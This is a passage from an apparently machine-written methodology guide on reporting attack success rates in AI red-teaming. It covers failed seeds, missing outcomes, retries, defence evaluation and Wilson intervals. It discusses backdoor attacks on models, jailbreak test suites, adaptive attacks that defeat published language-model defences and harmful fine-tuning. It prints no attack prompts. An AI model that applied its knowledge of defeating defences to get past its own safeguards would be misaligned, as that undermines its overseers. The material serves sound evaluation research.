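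Excluding patients from a trial's analysis can spoil the comparison because the remaining patients in each group may no longer be alike. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for planning trials, warns particularly about cases where patients in the two groups stop treatment at different rates or for different reasons. If an unpleasant drug drives away the sickest patients, those who stay will be healthier than the comparison group whether or not the drug works. The table above has a similar problem because it includes only the four best seeds for attack A but every seed for attack B.

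Clinical trials offer some evidence of how much exclusions change results. In *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues (2015) examined 310 trials from 43 systematic reviews, using odds ratios in which a lower number meant a greater benefit. Trials that reported a departure from intention-to-treat had odds ratios 0.83 times those of trials that reported the standard analysis (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.96). An odds ratio of 0.60 in the standard trials would correspond to about 0.50 in the others. The difference was about the same after Abraha and colleagues adjusted for whether the trials had excluded patients, so the exclusions may not be the whole explanation. Trials that depart from the standard analysis may also differ in other ways.

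The rest of the evidence is mixed. *Modified versus standard intention-to-treat reporting* found no association between modified analyses and favourable results, but its confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.62 to 2.61) was too wide to rule out a large effect. *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues, 2009) looked at 167 osteoarthritis trials, only 39 of which had clearly included every patient. Trials with exclusions showed somewhat larger benefits on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and it varied widely between the study's 14 groups of trials. Exclusions were clearly associated with larger benefits in four groups and smaller benefits in one. Nüesch and colleagues concluded that the direction of the bias is unpredictable.

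Leaving out failed seeds nearly always raises a single ASR. A team excludes these seeds because they did not produce a working attack, so their success rates are nearly always lower than those of the remaining seeds, and the formula at the start of this section shows that removing lower rates raises the ASR. A medical trial, by contrast, may lose patients from both groups and for many reasons, and some of those patients would have done well. When a team compares two attacks, the direction of the effect is uncertain again, since either attack may gain more from the exclusions. The medical evidence is therefore a better guide to comparisons than to the level of a single rate.

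### When leaving them out is unbiased

An analysis that leaves out some patients can still give the right answer to a narrower question. Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator*, consider trials that exclude patients who never began treatment. They divide patients into four groups: those who would begin whichever treatment they were assigned, those who would begin neither, those who would begin only the new treatment, and those who would begin only the alternative. The narrower question is how much the new treatment helps patients in the first group.

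The difficulty is that each patient is assigned only one treatment, so nobody can observe what the patient would have done with the other. A patient who began the new treatment might belong to the group that would begin either, or to the group that would begin only the new one. Comparing everyone who began treatment therefore mixes different kinds of patients. Kahan and colleagues show that the comparison is unbiased under two conditions:

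- Researchers can identify, in both groups, which patients failed to begin.
- The assigned treatment has no influence on whether a patient begins.

They apply these conditions to four real trials. One compared two ways of deciding how much fluid to give patients during emergency abdominal surgery, and a few operations were cancelled after randomisation. The analysis can safely leave those patients out, because surgeons were unlikely to cancel an operation over the method of giving fluids, and most did not know which method the patient would get. Another trial compared a drug with an identical-looking placebo, so knowing the treatment could not affect who began it.

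The other two trials fail the test. In the first, patients with chronic pain got either a group course or their usual care, and nobody can tell which of the usual-care patients would have attended the course. In the second, people trying to lose weight were offered either group sessions or appointments with a nurse. Attendance is visible in both groups, but people may well find one of the offers more appealing.

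The same conditions apply to attacks. Suppose a team trains ten base models from different seeds and then tries two backdoors on each. If three base models diverge before the team adds any backdoor, both attacks lose the same three seeds and neither can have caused the loss, so leaving out those models is fair to both. Leaving out failed runs would be unfair if the seeds controlled the training of the backdoored models and one attack's poisoned data made that training unstable, because the exclusion would hide a weakness of that attack.

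A problem like the one in the chronic-pain trial arises when a team compares backdoored models with clean ones, for example to see whether a backdoor reduces a model's ordinary accuracy. The team can drop the models in which the backdoor did not take hold, but it has no equivalent way to filter the clean models. If backdoors take hold mainly in models whose training went well, the remaining backdoored models will look better than they should, and the team may conclude that the backdoor does not reduce accuracy.

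Researchers who study attacks can come closer than doctors to observing the same subject under both treatments. They can train a clean and a backdoored model from the same seed, or run both attacks from the same seed, and keep only the pairs in which the attacks work. But this relies on the seed fixing the same things in both runs, and Smolyanskiy and Shock's seed that failed on only one type of graphics card suggests that it doesn't always do so.

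Without such pairs, a team can at least compare failure rates. According to Kahan and colleagues, a large difference between the groups is evidence that the treatment affects who begins. Six failures for attack A and none for attack B would be a clear warning. Equal rates are less informative. If A failed on seeds 1 to 3 and B failed on seeds 4 to 6, each would have seven usable seeds, but they would share only four.

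### The case for studying only working attacks

The narrower question is the right one for some research. Kahan and colleagues argue that it is often the most relevant one for doctors when patients fail to begin treatment. In the surgery trial, a patient whose operation is cancelled needs no fluids during surgery, so a surgeon learns little about which method to use from an average that includes such patients.

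Researchers studying how a backdoor works inside a model also have reason to leave out failed seeds. If they want to know which parts of the network respond to the trigger, they can't learn this from a model in which the backdoor never took hold. Including it would mix measurements from models with and without a backdoor. Oskin separated failed models from working ones in the readability study for a similar reason.

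Some quantities are undefined for a failed run. For example, researchers can't measure how much further training it takes to remove a backdoor if the model never had one. Duration of response in cancer trials has the same limitation, because it can be measured only in patients whose tumours shrink.

Even then, readers need to know how many runs the study left out. The FDA recommends that researchers who report an estimate for one group of patients also report what share of patients belong to that group, if they know it. For attacks, this share is c.

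A paper should also state what made a seed usable. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* found that drug companies used the term "modified intention-to-treat" for different exclusions. Some studies required at least one dose of the drug, others at least one follow-up measurement, and others both. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* therefore advises authors to avoid the term and describe exactly which patients each analysis includes. "Converged" and "usable" are just as vague, because research teams test for them in different ways.

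## Which failed runs are results, and which are missing measurements?

The all-seed ASR in the invented example includes 100 zeros for seed 4, whose training diverged. If a power cut had stopped that run halfway instead, the team would still have no working attack, but it would also have no evidence about how well the attack works with that seed. If the team then entered 100 failures, it would be reporting trials that never took place.

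Those 100 trials would be *missing outcomes*, meaning planned trials with no valid success-or-failure verdict. The usual test for telling them from real zeros is whether the attack procedure caused the failure. If it did, the trials count as zeros, because anyone who runs the attack with a new seed could meet the same failure. If something outside the procedure caused it, such as the network or the judge, the outcomes are missing.

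### Sorting failures by cause

| What happened | Did the attack cause it? | Count as | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack finished without success | Yes | Zero | None |
| Training diverged | Yes | Zero | Missing if faulty hardware corrupted the training |
| The attack's generator gave invalid output | Yes | Zero | Missing if an outage cut the output short |
| The attack reached its time limit | Usually | Zero | Missing if a slow service used up the time |
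| The service returned an error | Usually not | Missing | Zero if the attack provoked the error |
| The judge's answer was unreadable | No | Missing | None, but the judge can try again |
| The job died before it wrote a record | Often unknown | Missing | Zero if logs show that the attack ran out of memory |

A time limit is normally part of the attack, so if a team gives a search one hour and it finds nothing, the attack has failed. But if the search spent 50 of those minutes waiting because the model's provider was overloaded, the team has learned little about the attack.

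Service errors, by contrast, are missing measurements by default, because an outage provides no evidence about whether the attack works. The exception is when the provider suspends an account because of the prompts it sent, since a real attacker would lose the account too. An empty answer can be a refusal or an error. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluate a system that turns published jailbreak papers into reusable tests. They count an empty answer as a refusal, and so as a failed attack, only if the request succeeded, the answer ended normally and their rules for that model already allow for silent refusals. They record any other empty answer as a technical gap.

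An invalid prompt from the attack's own generator counts as a zero because an attacker would have nothing to send. Replacing invalid prompts with valid ones, as Maple and colleagues do, can overstate the success rate of the whole procedure.

With an unreadable verdict, the model's answer usually still exists, so the team can judge it again. (The garbled output in Lelle's study came from the security filter under attack, so there it was a result.)

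Jobs that fail without leaving a record are the easiest to overlook. Wu and colleagues distinguish the numbers of planned trials, rows in the results file and completed trials. If a trial fails before the attack reaches the model, the file may contain no row for it. A team that counts rows will then omit the trial without noticing, so it has to compare the file with the original plan.

### Planned trials and definite verdicts

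Once some outcomes are missing, a single rate is no longer enough. Wu and colleagues report three numbers. With N planned trials, S definite successes and F definite failures,

planned ASR = S ÷ N

definite ASR = S ÷ (S + F)

verdict coverage = (S + F) ÷ N

The planned ASR is therefore the definite ASR multiplied by the coverage. In one experiment they compared three versions of their system. The full version converts each paper into a structured summary with links to the source text, while the other two leave out either the links or the summary. Each version had 600 planned trials:

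| Version | Successes | Failures | No verdict | Planned ASR | Definite ASR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 525 | 54 | 21 | 87.50% | 90.67% | 96.50% |
| No links | 415 | 147 | 38 | 69.17% | 73.84% | 93.67% |
| No summary | 373 | 175 | 52 | 62.17% | 68.07% | 91.33% |

The full version leads the version without a summary by 25.3 points on planned ASR and by 22.6 points on definite ASR. The lead shrinks because the version without a summary has more than twice as many missing outcomes. Leaving out missing outcomes raises that version's rate by 5.9 points and the full version's by 3.2 points.

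Each denominator involves an assumption about the missing trials. The planned ASR counts them all as failures. The definite ASR is the rate the team would get if the missing trials had succeeded as often as the rest. The first assumption suits failures that the attack caused, and the second suits errors that occur at random. Wu and colleagues give only a combined count of missing outcomes for this experiment, so readers can't separate those caused by the generator, the service or the judge and recode them accordingly.

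Errors often don't occur at random. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues count a conversation as a success if any judged answer in it succeeds, even if an error occurred elsewhere. They count it as a failure only if the conversation reached a valid end and every verdict was a failure. This rule is sensible for each conversation, but a late error can then remove a failure from the count, though not a success that has already happened.

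Suppose an attack has 100 planned conversations. It succeeds on the first answer in 50 of them and never succeeds in the other 50. If an error affects the second answer in one in five conversations, all 50 successes still count, but 10 of the failures become missing. The definite ASR is then 50 ÷ 90, or 55.6%, while the planned ASR happens to equal the true rate of 50%.

The bias can also be downward. A refusal may take one sentence, while a full answer to a harmful request may run to several pages and time out. Suppose 50 of 100 answers would succeed, and a slow connection cuts off 10 of those 50 but none of the refusals. The definite ASR is then 40 ÷ 90, or 44.4%, and the planned ASR is 40%, both below the correct 50%.

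### Bounds for missing outcomes

A team that doesn't know why outcomes are missing can still work out how much they could matter. It first counts all of them as failures, then all as successes. With M missing outcomes,

lowest possible ASR = S ÷ N

highest possible ASR = (S + M) ÷ N

The lowest value is the planned ASR, and the distance between the two is the share of outcomes that are missing. For the three versions in the experiment above, the bounds are:

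| Version | All missing fail | All missing succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| No links | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| No summary | 62.2% | 70.8% |

The missing outcomes can't reverse the full version's lead over the version without a summary, which is between 87.5 − 70.8 = 16.7 points and 91.0 − 62.2 = 28.8 points. They could reverse the order of the versions without a summary and without links, whose ranges overlap slightly, but this is unlikely. Even if all 38 missing trials of the version without links had failed, at least 43 of the 52 missing trials of the version without a summary (83%) would have to succeed, compared with 68% of its judged trials.

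The bounds account only for missing outcomes. Wu and colleagues reused existing results for the full version, and their records are not enough to confirm that it had the same inputs, model settings or random seeds as the other two. Any differences in these could account for part of even the smallest possible lead.

In the five-seed example, a power cut during seed 4 would leave 100 of the 500 outcomes missing, a large share because there are so few seeds. The ASR could be from 255 ÷ 500 = 51% to 355 ÷ 500 = 71%, and the definite ASR would be 255 ÷ 400, or about 64%.

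A missing outcome matters much less in a large experiment. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested whether AI agents fix more software bugs if they plan first. They made 720 assignments, 240 for each of three ways of working, and got valid outcomes for 719. The missing one belonged to the group that could read the bug report while planning:

| How the missing run counts | Success rate | Lead over agents that planned without the report |
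|---|---|---|
| Failure | 109 ÷ 240 = 45.42% | 16.25 points |
| Success | 110 ÷ 240 = 45.83% | 16.67 points |

The lead was statistically significant whether or not the missing run counts as a failure. That choice changes the lead by 0.42 points, much less than the sampling uncertainty. If the run counts as a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is 7.1 to 25.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues decided to calculate both versions after the runs had stopped but before they looked at each group's results, so they could not choose the more convenient assumption. Their original plan had required valid outcomes for all 1,200 assignments in this experiment and a related one. Because one outcome was missing, they downgraded both experiments from confirmatory to supporting evidence.

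The agent itself caused this gap. While planning, it asked for a tool that the rules prohibited at that stage, and a limited number of retries did not resolve the problem. Judged by its cause, the run looks like a failure of the agent and therefore a zero. Zhang and colleagues treated it as missing because they had decided to do so for any error that prevented a valid outcome, whatever the cause. Another 66 runs in the same group also never got beyond planning, but they had valid outcomes and stayed in the analysis. The choice hardly matters for one run, though it could have changed the conclusion if there had been 50.

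Bounds stop being useful when too many outcomes are missing. An earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues lost 135 of 330 runs, mostly to errors in the software that managed the agents and in the connection to the models. With 41% of the outcomes missing, the bounds are 41 percentage points apart, whatever the success rate among the remaining runs. The researchers used that experiment only for exploration.

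### Rules for incomplete results

Some teams limit how incomplete a result may be. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a defence for AI agents that use tools. They remove a result from the main table if more than 5% of its test episodes had technical failures, such as a broken test environment or a timeout that persisted after the planned retries. The removed results go into an appendix with their causes. For each rate, they record the number of successes, valid episodes, invalid episodes and technical failures.

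A ceiling of 5% keeps the bounds at most 5 points apart. That is close enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 60%, but two defences that differ by 3 points could still swap ranks. Researchers also still need to check why runs failed. Li and colleagues treat an episode as a technical failure if the defence's code did not run when it should have. The cause may be a bug in the test software, but if the attack bypassed the code, the episode should count as a successful attack.

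In *Cortex*, Dinu and Zeba (2026) evaluate software that supervises coding agents. They exclude incomplete results and list the reason for each exclusion, so that a result based on three surviving seeds can't pass as a complete result based on five. They also warn that the estimate from the remaining results can be biased, and call for coverage figures and comparisons on the cases that both systems completed. Readers can use the listed reasons to check what caused each failure. Without that check, excluding incomplete results could remove a run that failed because of the attack, which would inflate the ASR just as leaving out a failed seed does.

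A stricter option is to score missing results as zero. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models understand people's intentions in videos, gives zero to any missing or invalid prediction and averages every model's scores over all 3,014 video segments. A model therefore can't improve its score by skipping hard segments. However, the rule would also penalize a model for predictions lost to a network fault.

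In their controlled comparisons, Pan and colleagues exclude any segment that lacks a valid prediction under even one of the conditions they compare. This keeps the segments the same for every condition, but the remaining segments may be easier than the full set.

A team can combine the two approaches by entering a zero when the model or attack fails and removing the trial from both sides of a comparison when the provider's service fails. Suppose attacks A and B face the same 100 prompts, and 10 of A's trials produce no verdict. Each attack succeeds on 60 of the other 90 prompts, and B also succeeds on 5 of the 10. If the service failed, the fair comparison excludes those 10 prompts, and each attack scores 60 ÷ 90, or 66.7%. If A's generator produced nothing usable for those prompts, A should score 60% and B 65%, because excluding the prompts would hide A's weakness.

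A failed trial has an obvious value in an ASR, but not in some other measures, such as time to success. Suppose five attack runs have a limit of 60 minutes each. Three succeed after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and two never succeed. Averaging only the successful runs gives 20 minutes, which makes the attack look fast. One remedy is to count every failure as a fixed time. Competitions between programs that solve logic problems, for example, often count each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. That rule would give an average of (10 + 20 + 30 + 120 + 120) ÷ 5 = 60 minutes here, while counting each failure as 60 minutes would give 36. Because the penalty is partly arbitrary and strongly affects the average, it is usually clearer to report the success rate and the time for successful runs separately.

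### Retries

A team can often fill in a missing measurement by rerunning the trial. Li and colleagues had ten test cases fail because of a software dependency. They reran these cases with the same configuration and matched the new results to the old cases by identifier. Their comparison of eight versions of the defence then had 9,336 scored outcomes and no technical failures. This is a good use of retries because a dependency failure gives no evidence about whether the attack would have worked.

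Retrying an attack because it failed is quite different. In the five-seed example, two runs in five fail. Suppose this is the true failure rate, and the team replaces every failed run with a run under a new seed. After one round of replacements, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs would still be failures. The expected ASR would be

0.84 × 84% + 0.16 × 1.5% = 70.8%

instead of 51%. A second round would raise it to 78.7%, and with unlimited retries it would approach 84%, the usable-seed ASR. The team would have five working seeds and no exclusions to report, yet the effect would be the same as leaving out the failed seeds. (If a real attacker would retry as well, the retries belong to the attack procedure and its cost.)

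Replacing failed runs can bias the result even when each replacement has a genuine technical reason, if the team looks for such reasons only after a run fails. Suppose one run in five has a harmless glitch in its log, such as a brief network interruption, which has no effect on whether the attack works. The team checks only the logs of failed runs and replaces every run that has a glitch. Since 40% of runs fail, it replaces 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of all runs, and 60% of the replacements work. This raises the share of working runs from 60% to 64.8% and the expected ASR from 51% to about 55%.

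A team avoids this problem by deciding before the experiment which errors allow a retry and how many retries each trial gets. The rule has to depend on things the team can see without knowing whether the attack succeeded, such as an error code from the service, and it has to apply equally to every attack and defence in a comparison. Li and colleagues fixed their retry policy in advance. Tava's plan for failed training runs allowed no replacements.

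Repeating only the step that failed also helps. When Wu and colleagues can't read a verdict, they ask the judge again about the same answer instead of sending the model another request. A new request could produce a different answer, which would give the attack a second chance. They never count a retry as an additional trial, so the denominator stays the same.

Retrying only after errors can still bias the success rate, because some errors depend on the outcome. If long answers often time out, and successful answers tend to be longer than refusals, then repeating each request until an answer arrives will collect too many refusals. The team can either raise the time limit or stop after the planned number of retries and record the outcome as missing.

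### Software defaults

Evaluation software often has a default way of handling failed trials. In the 2025 versions of Inspect, a widely used open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, an error in one sample (a single test item) stopped the whole evaluation by default. Users could choose to tolerate a certain number or share of errors. Samples with errors then received no score, so the reported rate covered only the others, like a definite ASR. A sample that reached its time or token limit was still scored, and an unfinished attack would normally score zero. These defaults broadly agree with the test of cause, but an error that the attack itself caused would still go unscored.

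The benchmark software that Dinu and Zeba describe handles missing checks inconsistently, in at least three ways. In its bug-fixing tests, a missing set of additional tests receives full marks. In its tests of whole applications, the software drops any user task it can't evaluate from both the numerator and the denominator, but gives a score of zero if it can't evaluate any of them. An application could therefore score 100% if one of its ten tasks succeeded and the software couldn't evaluate the other nine. Dinu and Zeba warn that missing evidence is not a pass and that comparisons need matching coverage.

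The meaning of a number in an output file may not be clear from its name either. In Wu and colleagues' software, a field for the judge's success rate has had different denominators in different reports. The denominator also varies within their paper. The comparison of the three versions divides by all planned trials, while a separate comparison of 30 jailbreak methods on three models divides by 160 completed trials for each method and model. The second comparison's overall ASR of 44.42% is therefore not a planned ASR, and reproducing it requires the counts as well as the percentage.

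Record-keeping errors can also hide a missing outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that their trial identifiers did not include the limit on how much text an agent could use, so the run with no valid outcome had the same identifier as a completed run in the related experiment with a higher limit. Matching runs by identifier alone could have filled the gap with the wrong result, so they matched on both the identifier and the limit instead.

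## Can counting failed attacks make a defence look too strong?

In the invented example, counting the two failed seeds lowers the ASR from 84% to 51%. This is the cautious choice for a team proposing the attack, because it weakens the team's own claim. But if another team runs the same attack against its own defence, gets the same five results and reports 51%, the 33-point drop makes the defence look stronger, even if the two runs would have failed without it.

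In an extreme case, an attack might fail with nine seeds in ten for reasons unrelated to the defence and always work with the tenth. A defence that does nothing would then have an all-seed ASR of 10%.

Researchers already make this kind of adjustment when they choose an attack's goal. An attack on an image classifier can aim for one particular wrong label or for any wrong label, which is easier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes in a footnote that papers proposing attacks usually test the harder goal and papers proposing defences the easier one. Both choices make the researchers' own claim harder to establish. By the same logic, an attack paper should count its failed runs, and a defence paper should also report the rate without them.

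### Failed attacks on image classifiers

Much of the early work on this problem concerns adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warned that attacks very often fail only because researchers made a correctable mistake in applying them. One of their checks is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change an image. The attack should then always succeed, because it could replace the image with a picture of something else. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failures are not evidence that the defence works.

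By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against attacks adapted to them, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all 13 defences they examined, using well-known techniques, and found that most added no robustness.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, measured how much a faulty attack can overstate a defence's strength. They repaired the attacks on seven defences and recorded the share of 100 images that each model still classified correctly under attack. This share was between 32% and 95% with the original attacks and between 0% and 9% with the repaired ones. They chose most of these defences because the original evaluations were known to be wrong, so the results show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

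One fault was that, in the four most widely used libraries for such attacks, a standard attack returned its last attempt even if an earlier one had succeeded. For one defence, this made a successful attack count as a failure on 23% of the images.

### Do evaluations of language models repeat the problem?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences for language models, most of which had a reported ASR near zero. Stronger attacks adapted to each defence raised the ASR above 90% for most of them. For two defences, a benchmark's fixed set of attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They consider the evaluation of such defences "strictly worse" than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

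The fixed attacks were weak, but nothing suggests that they malfunctioned. A weak attack can run as planned, so sorting runs into failed and usable ones would not have revealed the problem.

Beyer and colleagues found that one mistake in handling spaces, often invisible in the printed text, reduced an attack's success rate by 28%. Even across several reasonable set-ups, the same attack's success rate on the same model ranged from 71% to 85%. If a team changed such a detail only in its defended runs, it could measure a benefit from a defence that did nothing.

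Some evaluations also stop the attack too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences meant to stop people from making a released model harmful through further training. They ran each defence on four models at three learning rates, and put each undefended model through the same attack. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Some defences still helped, since one kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some models became harmful only as they lost general ability.

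Runs that reach a time limit normally count as failures, but when the developers of a defence set the limit, the number of failures partly depends on the limit they chose. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the length of the attack and checking whether it succeeds more often.

### Attacks that never reach the target

Defended systems can also look robust because they faced fewer attacks. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to attack three others in conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacker succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, one of five with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of five with GPT-5.2. However, the attacking model refused to write an attack in three rounds, all in conversations with Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that Gemini's rate of 20% cannot be compared directly with the other two.

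The paper describes the loss as three of Gemini's ten possible attack turns, but its averages imply 41 rounds over the five conversations, so the loss was about 7%. The refusals occurred in two conversations, and neither ended in a success. If both would have succeeded without the refusals, Gemini's rate would be 60%. That is unlikely, because the attacker still had at least eight other turns in each. The small number of conversations limits the comparison more, because a single success changes a model's rate by 20 points.

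Losing three turns in ten could matter a lot in a larger study. If each turn independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% over ten turns and 30% over seven. The measured attack success rates of two equally vulnerable models would then differ by 10 percentage points only because the attacker refused more often with one of them.

Refusals can be far more frequent. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. If every refusal counted as an unsuccessful attempt, even a target with no protection could not have an ASR above about 15%.

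Owiredu-Ashley suggests that something in Gemini's replies may have triggered the attacker's refusals. If so, the refusals are ordinary failures of this attack procedure and count as zeros when measuring its success rate. But those zeros are misleading as evidence of Gemini's safety, because a different attacking model might have sent the message. A comparison of targets should therefore state how many attacks reached each one. If conversations stop at the first success, this number can also be low because attacks succeeded early. Claude had the fewest rounds, 32, because two of its conversations ended with a successful attack in the first round.

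### Running each seed without the defence

A team can find out which runs would have failed anyway by running every seed against the undefended system first. Suppose it does this with ten seeds, and each run either succeeds or fails as a whole:

| | Succeeds against the defence | Fails against the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the defence | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fails without the defence | 0 | 4 | 4 |
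| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If "usable" means that the seed worked without the defence, the two rates are

all-seed ASR = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

usable-seed ASR = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

The 30% estimates the chance that one run of this attack with a new seed will defeat the defended system. The defence did not stop all of the other 70%, because four of the seven failures also happened without it. The 50% is better evidence about the defence itself, which stopped three of the six attacks that worked without it. Ten seeds give imprecise estimates of both rates, with 95% Wilson intervals of 11% to 60% for the first and 19% to 81% for the second.

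Each rate also needs the undefended rate for the same seeds beside it. The defence lowers the ASR from 60% to 30% over all ten seeds, and from 100% to 50% over the six usable seeds. The rate halves in both cases, but a reader who sees only "30%" may assume that the attack always works on an undefended system.

The fall from 100% to 50% could be partly luck. Suppose the seed has no lasting effect, and every run has a 60% chance of success with or without the defence. About six seeds in ten would then succeed without the defence, and only three or four of those six would succeed again with it. A useless defence would appear to have stopped the rest. The team can guard against this by running each seed twice without the defence, using the first run to select the usable seeds and the second to measure their undefended success rate.

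It should also run the four failed seeds against the defence. If luck alone decided every run, at least one of the four would succeed on the second attempt about 97% of the time. None does in the table, which suggests that these seeds are worse. Any success would also be a vulnerability that the usable-seed ASR leaves out.

The undefended rate shows, too, whether a test has any room to detect a benefit. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested guards, which are filters that block harmful requests before they reach a model. Two of the guards could not read the format in which the requests arrived, and one could:

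| Guard | Requests blocked, out of 100 | ASR on a model that refuses most requests | ASR on a model that answers most requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% | 60% |
| Two that could not read the format | 0 each | 4% each | 59% and 61% |
| One that could | 99 | 0% | 2% |

These two guards had blocked nothing, but the ASR of 4% looks excellent because the model was refusing the requests by itself. On the second model, the difference between the guards is obvious. Refusal counts can mislead in the same way. On a third model, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, but the guard had produced none of them.

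### Attacks that fail only against the defence

An attack can work perfectly on the undefended system and still fail against the defence because of a fixable fault. Many of the attacks that Pintor and colleagues repaired probably failed this way. When they ran the same standard type of attack on an ordinary classifier, it succeeded on every image. The undefended check would therefore have passed, and even the usable-seed ASR would have made the defence look too strong.

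A better check would use a system that closely resembles the defended one but is known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such systems for 13 published defences. For defences with a standard final layer, they kept the rest of the defended network and retrained that layer so that every image they tested had at least one adversarial example within the allowed changes. Then they ran the original attack on the modified system. If the attack could not find adversarial examples known to exist, its failure against the real defence was no reason to trust that defence.

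The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. They also tried random search on the modified networks, because a test that random search can pass would be too easy.

This method does not carry over directly to language models, which produce text instead of choosing a label, but a simpler check from Carlini and colleagues does. The team removes the parts of the defence meant to provide security, keeps any other changes to the model, and tests whether the attack now works. If the attack still fails, one of the other changes is probably interfering with it. Passing every such check would not prove that the defence is robust, because they detect only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

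### The strongest seed

A defence paper should also report its worst result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise, a defence against harmful further training. They used the developers' own model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training data, using five different random seeds. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five results was almost as bad as the undefended model's.

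The developers' published figures were within the range of the five new runs, and Qi and colleagues could reproduce them by turning the shuffling off. So the original measurement was correct, but it showed only one of the results the attack could produce. Trying several seeds also defeated the second defence, TAR.

The strongest seed gives a lower bound on vulnerability, because an attacker who finds that seed can do at least as well. If the five-seed example came from a test of a defence, this bound would be 90%, the rate for seed 1. An average of 51% would hide it. (How likely an attacker is to find such a seed depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.)

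The highest of several measured rates tends to be high partly by chance, so the team should retest the strongest seed on new prompts before treating its rate as a bound.

A low rate for the strongest seed is much weaker evidence in the defence's favour. If no seed scores above 5%, the defence may be good or the attack may be poor. For most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, the original attacks were too weak to show which was true.

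## How is a pooled Wilson interval calculated?

Researchers can show how uncertain an ASR from several seeds is by calculating a *pooled Wilson interval*, a Wilson confidence interval based on the total successes and total trials across all seeds.

### The pooling procedure

1. Before the experiment, fix the number of trials for each seed.
2. Add up the successes over all seeds.
3. Add up the planned trials over all seeds, failed runs included.
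4. Put the two totals into the Wilson formula.

In the invented example, the pooled total is 255 successes in 500 trials. Seed 4, whose training diverged, accounts for 100 of those trials and none of the successes. If its outcomes were missing instead, the team could calculate the interval twice, once counting all 100 trials as failures and once counting them all as successes.

The number of trials needs fixing in advance because pooling inflates the rate if a team stops testing poor seeds early.

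All the trials should also measure the same thing. Li and colleagues use a Wilson interval for the success rate of attacks adapted to their defence, but they don't pool results from different benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own definition of success.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose n trials are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. The observed success rate, p̂, then varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In roughly 95% of experiments, p̂ is within 1.96 standard deviations of p.

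The Wilson interval reverses this reasoning. Since the true rate p is unknown, we try every possible value of p and keep those for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The method is named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, who described it in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927).

For 255 successes in 500 trials, the observed rate p̂ is 51%. If the true rate were 47%, the standard deviation would be √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 500), or 2.23 percentage points. The observed rate is 4 points away, which is 1.79 standard deviations, so the interval includes 47%. If the true rate were 46%, the observed rate would be 2.24 standard deviations away, so the interval excludes 46%.

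There is no need to try the values one by one. If z stands for 1.96, the interval contains every p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is at or below zero between its two roots. These roots are the ends of the interval, and the quadratic formula gives them as

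[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 90% interval z is 1.645, and for a 99% interval it is 2.576.

Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, gives a simple interpretation of the formula. The centre of the interval is the success rate the team would get after adding z² imaginary trials, half of them successes. At 95% confidence, z² is 3.84, so the team would add 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures. According to Kahouadji, Wilson was inspired by Laplace's law of succession, an older rule that estimates a probability by adding one success and one failure.

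The imaginary trials pull the centre towards 50%. With 9 successes in 10 trials, the centre is 78.9% instead of 90%, and the interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%. With hundreds of trials, the pull is tiny.

The half-width, which is the distance from the centre to either end, is z times a standard error. To get the standard error, we average the variance of a single trial at the observed rate, p̂(1 − p̂), with the variance at a rate of 50%, which is ¼. The first variance has a weight of n and the second a weight of z². We then divide this average by n + z² and take the square root. The half-width is therefore never zero, even if every trial has the same outcome.

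### The two rates in the example

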